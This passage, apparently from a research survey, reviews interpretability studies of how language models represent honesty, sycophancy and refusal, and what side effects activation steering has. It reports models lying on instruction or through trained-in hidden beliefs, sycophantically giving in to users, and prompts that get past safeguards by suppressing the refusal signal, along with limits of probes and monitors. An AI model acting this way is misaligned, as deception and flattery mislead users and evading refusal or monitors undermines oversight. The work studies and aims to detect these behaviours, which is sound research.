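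Lying about the right answer is different from recognising it, however, and detectors of lying have done worse. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, a judge that read the reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Activation probes therefore seem to get better with scale at detecting prompted lies, but they could still miss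 deception that has been deeply trained into a model.

### Lying on instruction and in character

Telling a model to lie can show where its internal representation of the truth diverges from what it says. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled about 97% of simple statements under the neutral instruction, but only about 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict its answers under all three instructions, which Long and colleagues take as a sign that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in the later layers.

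But they trained separate probes for each instruction to predict what the model would say, whether or not it was true. Under the deceptive instruction, a probe could therefore be accurate either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting a decision to say the opposite. Their sparse autoencoder analysis also found that deceptive instructions changed the activations most in the early to middle layers, earlier than we would expect if only the final choice of words differed.

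*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied characters whose beliefs differ from ours. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas and measured its reading of claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Darwin might have accepted. They used a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

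| Training | Rise in truth reading | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The misaligned model had no historical persona, so the researchers tested it on different claims, and the rows are not exactly comparable. Its truth reading rose most for statements that denied or defended historical atrocities. Even so, deeper character training made the model defend its false claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but changed its truth reading much less. The model with character training had come to believe its claims according to the behavioural tests, but mostly not according to the probe.

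The fine-tuning that caused misalignment also rotated the truth direction. Probes trained before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. A probe trained on the original model may therefore give misleading readings on a fine-tuned one.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) reports preliminary results from a November forum post that seem to disagree. When models from four families took on the role of a European scholar in 1500, they called between 41 and 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Their truth readings also moved towards the scholar's beliefs, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. Even a probe at the point where the model answers accounted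 for only 1 to 18% of the effect, although its readings closely matched the answers.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because both found truth readings that partly follow the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when a model was prompted to adopt a persona, false claims the character would have accepted got higher truth readings than matched claims the character would have rejected. The studies differ on how far the readings move, which could depend on where in the text the researchers took them. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes. If the result holds up, a truth probe could correctly predict a role-playing model's answers without measuring what causes them.

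### One feature, many, or a range?

If honesty were a single feature, a good probe for it would work on every kind of lie. Probes trained on facts fail on sycophantic lying, so if a general honesty direction exists, it must be hard to find. But probes transfer almost perfectly from definitions to empirical facts, which is evidence against the opposite view that each domain has its own unrelated notion of truth. Low cosine similarities are also much weaker evidence for that view once we account for how the activations vary.

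A range from general to specific directions explains both results, but this hypothesis could fit almost any pattern of success and failure. The best evidence for it comes from erasure, which revealed directions shared by some domains but not others. If the model had only one universal direction and a separate one for each domain, erasure would not have produced the selective failures that Ying and colleagues found.

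The range describes what linear probes can detect, but a model's behaviour may depend on something else. The general direction slightly worsened factual answers in the 8-billion-parameter model, and in Ghosh's experiments most of the persona's effect on answers did not pass through the truth directions. Whether a model speaks honestly could depend mainly on features that determine whose view it expresses, such as its own, the user's or a character's.

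An engineer who wants to separate honesty from caution therefore has to choose which kind of honesty to change. Making a chat model more accurate about facts may do little to stop it from agreeing with a mistaken user, because the direction for sycophantic lying has little in common with the others.

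## Are sycophancy and caution each one mechanism?

Sycophancy and caution, like honesty, each cover several behaviours. A sycophantic model may accept a user's false claim, praise mediocre work or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. A cautious model may refuse a dangerous request, ask what an unclear request means or avoid a risky action. If a single mechanism produces all the behaviours under one name, changing that mechanism should change them all. If there are several mechanisms, a developer could stop a model from flattering its users and find that it still agrees with their mistakes as often as before.

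### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sorted replies by whether the model agrees with the user's claim and whether its answer is correct:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model gives the same answer, that is sycophantic agreement. If the model also calls the user brilliant, the reply contains sycophantic praise. Praise can occur in any of the four cells.

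A model might also agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the correct answer. To rule this out, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without a suggested answer. The model had to assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one, and produce it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

Praise can't be checked against a correct answer, so they made it plainly excessive. In one example, the user is introduced as a mathematics professor, and the model calls them insightful for a question about 18 − 12. To keep the praise direction from detecting only complimentary words, they included phrases such as the unflattering "perfectly adequate" and the flattering "terribly effective".

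The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at the end of the reply, using nine sets of arithmetic problems and simple statements. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

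A classifier mistook 42% of sycophantic agreements for genuine ones in the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 7% in the late layers. The model seems to represent whether the reply agrees with the user before it represents whether that agreement is correct.

But the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions, so most of the sycophantic examples must be replies that the researchers supplied. The activations therefore show how a model represents a sycophantic reply already in the text, which may differ from how it generates one.

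### Can the behaviours be steered separately?

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the residual stream while the models answered new questions. They pushed towards sycophantic agreement and praise, and away from genuine agreement. The table shows the size of the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
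|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The side effects were small except when steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where they were about a fifth as large as the main effect. Steering also remained selective in Qwen3-30B after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

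For the two kinds of agreement, though, this test was too easy to pass. Before steering, the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. So steering towards sycophantic agreement could not raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement could barely lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreeing with the user could have produced the same results.

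A harder test avoids most of this problem. It uses 2,451 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, without the filter for what the model knows. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 percentage points and lowered genuine agreement by 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points, nearly half its original rate, and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The effects are modest, but both behaviours had room to change, so this test is better evidence that they can be steered separately.

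The researchers also tested conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic direction made the model give in an average of 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes respectively.

The evidence on praise comes mostly from the synthetic data. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are". Steering with the praise direction hardly changed agreement on the TruthfulQA questions, but neither of the more realistic benchmarks tests flattery, so the researchers had no realistic measure of its effect on praise.

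Earlier experiments used one vector to steer sycophancy as a whole. Sycophancy could still be several separate behaviours, because a difference in means taken from mixed examples can overlap with the direction for each of them. Steering with that vector then changes several behaviours at once.

### One tendency to agree, combined with truth?

The contrast between sycophantic and genuine agreement is also a contrast between false and true answers. The later layers might therefore separate the two by truth, without any feature specific to sycophancy. Suppose the activations at the end of a reply are

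h = μ + αa + τt

Here μ is the average activation, α is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and τ is 1 if its answer is true and −1 if it is false. The direction a carries agreement and t carries truth. If the examples cover the four cells of the grid equally, comparing sycophantic agreement with all the other replies gives a direction proportional to a − t. The same comparison for genuine agreement gives a + t. If a and t are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of these two directions is

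(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine similarity between a + t and a − t is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak, and falls to 0 when it is as strong as the agreement signal. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results could therefore come from a single agreement feature and a truth signal that grows stronger in the middle layers. This could also explain why steering is selective, since steering along a − t does not change the component along a + t when a and t are equally long.

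This explanation is an inference from the geometry, and Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. A simple version of the explanation also does not easily account for Ying and colleagues' finding that probes trained on facts barely detect sycophantic lying. If the explanation is right, sycophantic agreement combines two more basic features, though an engineer could still steer the combination without changing genuine agreement.

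Not every steering vector is selective in this way. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied clearly different parts of activation space, but that its steering direction lay about equally in both, so steering along it would probably affect both kinds of agreement. The direction came from layer 8. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement still had nearly the same direction at that layer, so a later layer might have given a more selective steering direction, although layer numbers don't correspond exactly between models.

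### Facts, opinions and motives

Even sycophantic agreement may involve more than one mechanism. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two ways a model gives in when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, the model takes a neutral position on the user's opinion, then endorses that opinion.

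The researchers borrowed a test from cognitive science called double dissociation. Two processes are distinct if damage can impair either one while leaving the other intact. For each model and each kind of sycophancy, they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not, and the models wrote the decisive replies themselves. They then tested whether a probe trained on one kind could detect the other. The table gives the AUROC:

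| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind as on its own. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could move the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 percentage points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector.

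With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14% before the replies became unclear too often. When they set the strengths of the two vectors separately, they reached 7%. The improvement for factual sycophancy was smaller, from 11% to 9%.

Factual and opinion sycophancy may share a mechanism in some models but not in others. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar structure in every model they examined, but they were separating agreement from praise and true claims from false ones, so the two studies do not conflict. Baez and colleagues warn that their datasets may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Similar wording, such as an apology before giving in, could also make two kinds of sycophancy look more alike than they are.

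Another proposal divides sycophancy by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave a Gemma-2 model personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge that read only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while probes of the activations were always correct from layer 14 onwards.

But the three personas had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also created the modes through the situation alone, without a persona. Probes reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but they could still have been detecting the kind of situation. Probes trained in one setting and tested in the other reached 81.7% at best, after the researchers corrected for a constant shift between the settings.

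Other results from Jain and colleagues suggest that the three modes are variations on one core mechanism more than three separate mechanisms. All three shared a dominant direction and used many of the same attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that mode's effect, but removing a mode's directions changed the output by less than 7%. The directions were therefore enough to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it.

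People also seem to regard sycophancy as one trait with several aspects. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's ratings of chatbots had three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters disliked obsequiousness and liked excitement, but the paper still describes a coherent construct underlying all three. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) likewise treats praise and less direct forms of affirmation as one tendency to flatter and affirm users. These are judgements about how replies come across, and several mechanisms could produce replies that come across the same way.

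### Looking for a direction before the reply

Most of these directions come from replies that already contain the agreement. It is harder to predict whether a model is about to give in. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, objected to their answers, and let them answer again. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

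The two models differed in how they responded to each kind of pressure. Qwen gave in most often to a simple "Are you sure?", doing so 49.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama showed the opposite pattern, giving in 37.8% of the time to the simple question and 52.4% to the emotional appeal. Which model looks more sycophantic could therefore depend on the kind of pressure a test uses.

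Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction at the last token before the second answer. In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, a difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. The AUROC was 0.81 on the examples used to compute the direction, but with so many dimensions and so few examples, the method can separate almost any two groups.

With more data, the best score on new questions was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, both below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set beforehand for a usable direction. The same method scored 1.000 at detecting whether the user had objected, so it could find a strong signal, but an objection is much easier to detect than a decision to give in.

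The failure may reflect the small size of the models or the fact that Aamir and Bin Adil looked only at the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined individual attention heads in Gemma-3. The heads with the clearest sycophancy signal attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the disagreement occurs. According to the paper, steering works at these heads because they control which earlier text influences the reply.

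In a different model, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) did find a difference-in-means direction that steers whether the model gives in. Its best vector came from pairs of replies that stated the decision explicitly, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake". That vector may represent the act of giving in better than what leads up to it. A direction can therefore work for steering even if it cannot predict that the model will give in.

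### One direction for refusal, or many?

Researchers have studied caution mostly through refusal, which is only one part of caution but easy to recognise in a reply. The best-known study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), compared chat models' mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding the difference between these means to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing most harmful ones.

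This showed that one direction can control refusal, but other directions might control it too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on behaviour instead of averaging activations. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone with n dimensions contains every combination

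r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the amounts λ is negative. In two dimensions, for example, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Every direction in the cone affects refusal. Negative amounts are excluded because a push backwards along one direction could cancel a push forwards along another.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider. The 14-billion-parameter model's residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token, compared with 1,536 in the smallest model.

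Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers. The researchers tested this with a new refusal direction perpendicular to the original one. Removing either direction weakened the other's signal in later layers, so the two were not independent.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer examined. Because the test compares activations after the model has processed the change, it can detect interactions that the angle between u and v does not show.

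Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, although each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, changing several together had more effect than changing one, as we would expect if they contributed separately. But the researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, generated using the original refusal direction, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also showed that suitable input text could change the reading of one independent direction, but this does not show how much the model relies on that direction for ordinary requests.

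*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, and others involved requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

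Steering along any of these directions changed how often the model refused in much the same way. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as they do when only the threshold for refusing changes. At the strengths reported in most detail, the model refused nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. But the researchers found a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at lower strengths. Some directions unrelated to safety did take effect more gradually.

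The directions did change how the model refused. One made it stress that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral or legal objections. The different kinds of refusal shared a core of sparse autoencoder features, but a larger number of features were specific to certain styles or topics.

Removing the directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests they had previously declined for reasons other than safety. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, while removing it tests whether the model can refuse without it. The results suggest that several kinds of input can activate a common final stage of refusal.

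### Judging harm and refusing

A model's recognition of danger and its refusal could each occur without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a difference between the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect the judgement of harm, and those at the end of the prompt the decision to refuse.

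Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish them. So they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as how to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

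The refusal direction might leave "No" unchanged simply because it makes words that often begin refusals more likely, and "No" is one of them. In comments on the researchers' forum post, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may produce refusal words more directly than it represents a decision to decline. The change to "Certainly" is therefore stronger evidence about the harm direction than the unchanged "No" is about the refusal direction.

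The separation may help explain why some prompts get past a model's safeguards. Zhao and colleagues found that some of these prompts lowered the refusal reading while the harm reading stayed high. A detector based on the harm reading performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to recognise unsafe content.

Later studies also found that harm and refusal have different directions, but that their readings can be closely related. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the refusal reading followed the harm reading across requests. Nearly perpendicular directions can still have correlated readings if training has taught the model to refuse what it judges harmful. A harm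 detector may then help least with requests the model already refuses, and most in the less common cases where the two readings differ.

To make a model more cautious, an engineer could therefore try to improve the model's judgement of harm, or make refusal depend more closely on that judgement. Pushing the model along the refusal direction mostly makes it refuse more, without doing either.

### Does the model use the directions that steer it?

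A vector that changes behaviour might enter the computation at a point the model does not normally use. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether this happens for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They divided the model into components (attention layers and blocks of neurons) and treated each component's contribution to another as an edge. A circuit is a set of these edges.

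For each trait, they looked for a circuit that produces the reading along the trait vector and another that carries the effect of steering from there to the reply. They scored a circuit C by comparing a normal run with one that they had altered:

F = (m(C only) − m(altered)) / (m(normal) − m(altered))

Here m is the quantity of interest, such as the reading along the vector. In the run called "C only", the edges in C keep their normal values and all other edges take their values from the altered run. A score of 100% means the circuit restores the whole difference, and the researchers counted 85% as enough. To study how steering passes through the model, they used the steered run as the normal run and the unsteered run as the altered one.

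| Part of the computation | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the reading | 699 edges restore 99% | 14,656 edges restore 77% |
| Carrying a steering push to the reply | 8,000 edges restore 87% | 2,998 edges restore 92% |

The 699 edges for refusal are 0.27% of the 260,956 available. The sycophancy direction in the table is averaged over the words of the reply, and the largest connected circuit tested for it fell short of 85%. A second sycophancy direction, taken from the end of the prompt, needed 16,451 edges to reach 85%.

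A separate test measured how much refusal depends on the reading along the refusal vector. The researchers disrupted the 3,000 edges that contributed most to that reading, which reversed the model's preference for refusing harmful requests. Restoring only the reading at one layer recovered 94.2% of what was lost. Disrupting the same number of random edges had little effect. In this model, the refusal vector seems to be part of a compact pathway that the model uses to refuse.

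Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu got a different result for sycophancy. They instructed the model either to be sycophantic or not to be, and compared its preference for a sycophantic answer under each instruction. Replacing only the reading along the sycophancy vector with its value from the non-sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the difference. Replacing everything else at the same layer removed 48.5%, and replacing both removed 80.8%. Most of the instruction's effect therefore did not depend on the vector alone.

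Steering with that vector still lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and almost the whole effect passed through the 2,998 edges in the table. Steering can evidently make the later layers produce less sycophantic text, even though the model's own sycophancy also depends on information outside the vector. The role vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* support the same conclusion, since they reduced sycophancy despite having little in common with the purpose-built vector.

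The contrast between the traits is less certain than it appears from these figures. The study covers one model, and it tested refusal and sycophancy differently. For refusal, the altered run lacked the refusal direction, which may favour a compact circuit built around that direction. The sycophancy came from explicit instructions, and it might arise differently when a user disagrees or asks for praise. Edge counts for different parts of the model are also not directly comparable.

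Even so, the sycophancy result is a reason not to treat a successful steering vector as the trait itself. A developer could use this vector to make the model less sycophantic, but a monitor that read only this vector could miss sycophancy that arises elsewhere in the computation.

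## What else changes when one trait is steered?

Most of the steering experiments described so far measured only the steered trait and one or two others. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement with almost no effect on praise or genuine agreement. But a vector that doesn't affect those two could still make the model less thorough or quicker to refuse. Two studies tested for a much wider range of side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours, and *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested steered models on 18 datasets, most of them about safety.

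### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

The list Ong and colleagues used ranges from general qualities of an assistant, such as thoroughness and initiative, to habits in coding, teaching and customer support. Most items are narrower than honesty or caution, and some are parts of those traits, such as "uncertainty disclosure" (honesty) and "refusal strictness" (caution). The researchers studied three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to the residual stream at a middle layer. They counted a direction as working only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

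A cross-effect is the change in one behaviour caused by steering another. The researchers arranged these in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They measured each entry, such as the effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure, using 96 prompts of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks and borderline harmful requests. The prompts need to vary because a model can't show that it has become stricter about refusing unless some prompts give it a reason to refuse.

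The model answered each prompt four times at each of five steering strengths, ranging from a push against thoroughness to a push towards it. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, acted as judge and scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for uncertainty disclosure. The slope β of this line is the change in score per unit of steering strength, and the matrix entry is the average slope:

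M = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β₉₆) / 96

The total change in score across the range of strengths is Δ = wM, where w is the width of the range. If the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the average score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, then M is 5, w is 0.08 and Δ is 0.4. A developer who steered in only one direction would see about half of this change.

To check that an entry was more than noise, the researchers compared it with the variation between prompts:

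t = M / (s/√96)

Here s is the standard deviation of the 96 slopes, so an entry can fail the test if the effect differs greatly from prompt to prompt. Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 entries to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects. The researchers used a stricter threshold, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant entries below 5%.

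Even so, 33% of the entries were significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, less than a tenth of the distance from 1 to 4, but some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative by 1.09 points, and steering it towards minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

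Adding random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check covered just a few cases, but it suggests that the side effects do not come from simply disturbing the activations. The results were also fairly repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt each matrix from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

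### One pattern behind many side effects

With thousands of entries, a matrix like this could contain hundreds of unrelated links. Instead, a single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model. In this pattern, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is roughly a product of two numbers:

Δᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

Ong and colleagues interpret the pattern as a contrast between elaborate and terse replies. In their view, aᵢ is how much steering behaviour i makes replies more elaborate, and bⱼ is how much the score for behaviour j rises when replies are more elaborate. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise together, while punchy writing and minimal answers fall.

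Much of the apparent entanglement between two behaviours may therefore come from a difference in style that affects both. If steering for honesty makes a model write longer and more detailed replies, the model may also give more warnings, even if honesty and caution are not otherwise connected. But elaboration does not explain everything, because about half of the significant effects kept most of their size after the researchers removed the shared pattern, and 80 to 85% kept their sign.

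The link between elaboration and safety also differed between models. The main safety behaviours had little to do with the shared pattern in the two Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, refusal strictness and the withholding of dangerous details were closely tied to it. Steering towards longer replies could therefore have little effect on caution in one model and affect it considerably in another.

### Effects with opposite signs

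Two entangled behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Depending on the model, 18 to 26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these opposite-sign pairs passed when the researchers retested them with a stricter method that required both signs to hold.

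The shared pattern alone could produce such a result. A thorough reply is elaborate and has more room to mention doubts. A model pushed to express doubt might instead give a short, less thorough answer and say that it is unsure. In the formula, both behaviours would have a positive b, but a would be positive for thoroughness and negative for uncertainty disclosure. Ong and colleagues do not test this explanation.

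Steering behaviour A can raise behaviour B even when steering B lowers A, because the direction that changes a behaviour can differ from the one that measures it. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A's score is the dot product of the activations with (1, −0.5), and B's score is their dot product with (0.5, 1). Adding A's steering vector raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.5. Adding B's steering vector raises B's score by 1 but lowers A's by 0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity alone would suggest no side effects.

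Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A. Any forecast based only on this number must therefore give the same sign for the effect of steering A on B and the effect of steering B on A. If those effects have opposite signs, at least one forecast will be wrong. Most pairs do not have opposite signs, so this alone would not make cosine useless, but it explained only 1 to 19% of the variance when the researchers used it to predict the cross-effects of behaviours left out of the fitting.

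Adjusted versions of the measure did somewhat better, reaching at most 23%. One of them, like the Mahalanobis cosine that Ying and colleagues used to compare truth probes, accounts for how the activations vary. It worked best in the Gemma models, while the ordinary cosine worked best in Qwen. A developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to trust.

Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much it weakens refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering unrelated traits weakened refusal in three models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they cite earlier work that found such a relationship. Ong and colleagues found none in their models. One reason may be that Li and Kasneci tested deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards,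 while the 96 prompts Ong and colleagues used contained only borderline requests. A low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is not enough to show that a steering vector is safe.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that steering one trait can change another even when the two directions are perpendicular. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, including one that explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the trained model towards the duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its replies, though only at certain layers and strengths. The same steering had no such effect on a model that had not seen the documents. When the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions, making them perpendicular, the rate still reached 60%. The model had evidently learned to associate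 the two behaviours, so that steering towards one could trigger the other in later layers.

### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues tried to improve on cosine by estimating what happens to a steering vector on its way through the network. They ran each model on ordinary prompts without steering and recorded the activations at two places: the layer where they would add the vector, and another layer four or five further on. From these recordings they fitted a matrix W, called a propagation map, which predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. At the later layer they also trained a probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score for each behaviour j. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

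predicted effect = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector. The map carries the push forward, and the probe measures how far it moves the reading for behaviour j. Swapping the two behaviours gives (Wvⱼ)·rᵢ, which can have the opposite sign. The method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies, compared with about 128,000 steered replies to measure the whole matrix.

To test the method, the researchers flagged the 10% of effects that it predicted would be largest. It predicted the right sign in 68 to 78% of these cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58%. But ordinary cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75% of the cases flagged by its own predictions. On pairs where both methods could make a prediction, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

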